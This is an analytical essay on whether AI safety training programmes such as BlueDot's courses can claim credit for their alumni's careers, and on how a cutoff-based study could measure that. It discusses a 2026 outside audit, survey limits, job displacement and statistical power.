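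All this help makes the course's share of the credit harder to isolate, and the grants add a selection effect. BlueDot looks for "evidence that you are already moving", and it doesn't require that the move depend on its money. It only asks what the grant would change, such as whether someone could start sooner or work full-time. That seems a sensible way to award grants, but it means some recipients would have made the move anyway.

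Eighty-four people are too few to explain a 25% placement rate among thousands of graduates. The Rapid Grants could matter more if BlueDot counts a grant-funded project as an impactful role, because it could then create some of the roles it reports. The first 77 grants averaged about $650 and went mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical safety research, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most paid for computing. But recipients don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, so an unknown number are not alumni.

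The in-person programmes make it even harder to tell what the courses can claim credit for, because BlueDot has picked some participants from its own courses. In autumn 2025 it brought seven people from its AGI Strategy course to London for five days. BlueDot Impact's *Announcing Incubator Week v2* reported that one start-up from that week, Exona, which works on pricing the risks of AI models, received £50,000, worked from BlueDot's co-working space and was already hiring. For the next round BlueDot invited the "strongest, most entrepreneurial participants" from the course. Exona's founders are course alumni in roles that BlueDot would surely count as impactful, but it is impossible to tell how much of that they owe to the course's reading and discussion.

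By late 2026 BlueDot was also recruiting for the Deep Field Fellowship, eight weeks of full-time work in San Francisco with flights, housing and food paid for. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes it as suitable for people who are new to the field but have decided to work in it. At 40 hours a week, a fellow would spend eight times as long on it as on the governance course. Suppose 25 of 100 governance graduates find relevant jobs, and six of the 25 had also been on the fellowship or received a large grant. The course alone could then account for at most 19 of the jobs, and for fewer if some of those 19 graduates would have found theirs without it.

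## 2026: an outside audit and the problem of crediting the course

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field audited 17 programmes that prepare people for AI safety work, including BlueDot. The results appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. None of the programmes had published results for a comparison group. Those that discussed what participants would have done without the programme had only asked the participants themselves.

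The auditor used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live page. Two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats beside their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had announced which outcomes it would count before a class began. The audit covered only what the programmes had published, so some may have better evidence that they haven't released.

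BlueDot did poorly in the audit. The auditor particularly criticized the 25% claim for lacking a definition, denominator and method. That criticism is fair for the homepage, but it would be too harsh for BlueDot's 2024 study of the alignment class, which did describe its method. BlueDot does not seem to have replied.

The auditor also thought that the programmes with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that his programme had more money than any of the others and tried to share a lot of data. He suspected that AI Safety Camp had paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise funds. His explanation seems plausible, and 17 programmes are too few to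 establish a pattern.

### Would it have happened anyway?

According to the auditor, a placement adds to the field only if the alumnus would not have got the job without the programme and nobody equally good would have filled it instead. Otherwise, the programme has at most changed who holds the job.

Alumni surveys can only help show whether an alumnus would have reached the same job without the course. Ruth, the invented civil servant, can say when she first heard of AI governance and whether she had already applied for jobs, but she probably doesn't know who came second for her post.

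Even about her own career, an alumna's answer is weak evidence. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds in 2024, and 72 people (46%) replied. Asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she owes her paper to MATS could honestly answer "possibly", so the 78% could reflect a large effect or a small one. An unsigned analysis of a later survey of 123 MATS alumni treated the answers as an upper bound on the fellowship's impact, because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

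In the 2024 survey, 30% also said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor thought this might be the most significant finding, since people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is a reasonable guess, but people willing to work unpaid might still not have found a mentor on their own.

People can also like a programme that doesn't achieve its main aim. The team behind an advice service for farmers tested it in 2024 with both a satisfaction survey and a randomised trial, and described the results in an article on NextBillion, a site about business and development. More farmers recommended the service than criticised it, but the trial showed that it had failed to teach them better farming practices, as it was mainly meant to do.

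Only employers can say much about who else would have filled a job. One commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* supposed that an organisation might get 300 to 500 applicants for a post and turn away many who were about as capable as the person hired. An estimate quoted in the audit put the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, while the field was short of senior mentors and experienced managers. This supports the view that displacement is mostly a problem in junior posts.

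The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else made the final round and what they would have done if that person had not applied. None of the 17 programmes had published such evidence. 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 headhunting cases in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Even in those cases, the employer might have found someone just as good another way.

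### What other programmes have published

An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp shows how much the credit a program can claim depends on the method. Holton and Yagudin, who published it in January 2024, looked up 101 people from three of the camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

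Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp. Of the 24 who replied, four (17%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%. They estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

BlueDot claimed that 20 of its 342 alignment students (5.8%) would not otherwise have entered the field, which is within the same range. But the two figures don't corroborate each other much, because BlueDot counted people who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, while Holton and Yagudin counted people with new publications and no research background. Neither study had a comparison group, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that camp attendees are already interested in the subject. AI Safety Camp had also commissioned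 Holton and Yagudin's study from Arb Research, whose directors were alumni of the camp.

The audit led to one new publication. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, released an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't reply, and a full cost per outcome. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next class.

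Programmes outside AI safety have gone further. Future Academy put its total cost, including salaries, at $229,726, or about $10,000 for each career contribution it thought would not have happened otherwise. It warned that its conclusions could easily change within six months. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes a rigorous follow-up study of a 2023 fellowship for young people. The results were disappointing, and Leaf gave its residential programmes a lower priority.

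### Comparing people on either side of the line

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity as a remedy. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) used this approach at all 35 public universities in Texas, comparing applicants whose test scores barely got them in with applicants who barely missed. Barely getting in made a student 12 percentage points more likely to ever earn a bachelor's degree.

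Suppose BlueDot scored every application to the governance course out of 100 and offered a place to everyone who scored at least 70. An applicant who scored 71 and one who scored 69 are probably about equally keen and able, and a different assessor might have swapped their scores. If their careers then diverge, the most likely reason is that only one was offered a place.

BlueDot would first need to define success. The auditor suggested full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision, which researchers can usually check on LinkedIn without a survey. Job titles are a less reliable guide to governance work, so a study of the governance course would need a broader definition and probably a short questionnaire. The people classifying the jobs should not know which applicants were admitted.

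Next, BlueDot would plot success against application score, fit one line to the applicants below 70 and another to those above, and measure the gap between the lines at 70. If the lower line reaches 20% there and the upper line starts at 26%, the offer of a place raised the success rate by six percentage points. Comparing the average success rate on each side would overstate the course's effect, because people with higher scores will tend to do better with or without it.

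Some people who are offered places never finish. If 75% of those just above the cutoff complete the course, nobody below it does, and the offer has no effect on those who drop out, the effect on people who complete the course is 6 ÷ 0.75, or eight points.

BlueDot already has much of the data it needs in its application scores, though staff may admit someone with a score of 66 or turn down someone with 74. The method can still work with these exceptions if BlueDot keeps the original scores and groups people by score. It fails if staff raise the scores of people they like, because the applicants just above the line would then be the ones staff favoured.

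### How well BlueDot's courses fit

The auditor says all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants. That fits the governance course in spring 2026 but not the 2022 alignment course, which made offers to 76% of applicants. A cutoff study can work without a high rejection rate, but it needs many applicants close to the cutoff on both sides, and the 2022 course rejected only 108 people in all.

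Rejected applicants can also study much of the same material. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* lists about 16 hours of governance readings that anyone can work through alone. The comparison would therefore measure what enrolment adds, such as the discussions, the facilitator, the deadlines and the introductions to employers. That is the right measure for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, but it leaves out any benefit from the free curriculum.

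Some rejected applicants will get other help, and anyone who took BlueDot's AGI Strategy course instead would still be a BlueDot student. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges every organisation to send rejection letters that direct people to other ways of building their skills. The more these letters help, the smaller the course's measured effect will be, so BlueDot would need to record what rejected applicants did next.

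Using applicants' data for research also raises a privacy problem, because they gave their details to get onto a course. The auditor advised programmes to seek fresh consent or document a legitimate reason for using the data. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

### How many people it would take

The table gives hypothetical results for a simpler comparison between everyone admitted and everyone rejected. The first row uses the actual numbers admitted and rejected in 2022 and the 36% of the class later found in the field, but the 25% for rejected applicants is invented. Every number in the other rows is invented. The margin of error is for 95% confidence.

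| Admitted | Rejected | Share working in the field | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 108 | 36% and 25% | about 10 points |
| 800 | 800 | about 20% in each group | about 4 points |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | about 20% in each group | about 2 points |

The variance of each group's success rate is that rate times the failure rate, divided by the number of people in the group. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the two variances added together, which is 9.6 points for the 2022 numbers. A study of that size would probably have missed the 5.8-point effect that BlueDot claimed. A study with about 800 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

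A true cutoff study needs even more people, often several times as many, because applicants far from the cutoff provide little information about what happens at it. Most of the audited programmes are far too small. MATS now takes about 120 fellows in a round, and some others take fewer than 20, so the auditor proposed pooling data across programmes. BlueDot has taught more than 10,000 people and is one of the few that might have enough participants on its own. It doesn't publish enrolment for the governance course, so it is unclear whether that course would be big enough without combining several rounds.

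Even a very large study would not measure displacement, and competition for jobs could exaggerate the result. For example, 100 admitted and 100 rejected applicants might compete for the same 40 jobs. Without the course, each group would get 20. With it, the admitted group would get 25 and the rejected group 15. The study would show a ten-point effect, even though the course had not changed the number of people working in the field.

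### The debate under the audit

Several commenters worried that a cutoff study would study the wrong people. One, who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes, said that a class of 15 exists mostly for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Those three are unlikely to have barely got in. The statistical point is correct. *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* (Rokkanen, 2015) explains that a cutoff identifies effects for marginal applicants, and that extending them to anyone else takes stronger assumptions.

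The auditor replied that the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admissions cutoff, because exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without it. That is a reasonable guess for young researchers who already want to work on AI safety, but it is less convincing for a senior diplomat who had never considered AI policy until she took the governance course. A study of applicants near the cutoff would help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but it couldn't settle whether the course should exist.

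Programmes also probably cannot identify exceptional applicants reliably. In an unsigned 2026 analysis of several rounds of applications to MATS, application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. If BlueDot's scores are similarly noisy, some people who go on to excel will have scored near the cutoff, but too few for researchers to learn much about them from a study.

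Kidd objected that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't need every job to be one they would otherwise have missed. The auditor welcomed this, since the time from application to first job is easy to compare between admitted and rejected applicants. BlueDot makes a similar claim about most of its 2022 class. If 25% of admitted applicants and 15% of rejected ones had relevant jobs after six months, but 36% of both groups had them after two years, the course would have sped up careers without increasing the number of people who eventually entered the field.

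Another commenter pointed out that choosing good applicants is itself useful to employers because it saves them time on the first sift. The auditor agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost to find the same person. BlueDot shares candidates' data with partner organisations, so it may well provide this benefit. But it could provide much of it without teaching anybody, by assessing applicants and passing on a shortlist.

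Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, which funds both MATS and BlueDot, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without publishing them. He guessed that it had done the same for its other large grantees, which would include BlueDot. Unpublished evaluations may help the funder choose grants, but nobody else can check their assumptions, and choosing the best available grant is a different task from estimating a course's effect. After reviewing almost 500 applications for careers grants, Coefficient Giving noted that applicants varied widely in monitoring their outcomes, and said it was considering work on clearer standards.

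The sharpest disagreement was over randomising places. A lottery among good applicants would give cleaner evidence than a cutoff, but Kidd thought it was impractical for MATS because he expected AGI within a few years, results would take 6 to 18 months, and the volunteer mentors insist on choosing their own fellows. The auditor answered that a study of past applicants would not require a lottery or make any class worse.

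Kidd's argument about mentors barely applies to BlueDot, because its students join discussion groups and don't each need a senior researcher to choose them. If BlueDot has 50 places left and 100 applicants it can barely tell apart, it would lose almost nothing by choosing among them by lottery.
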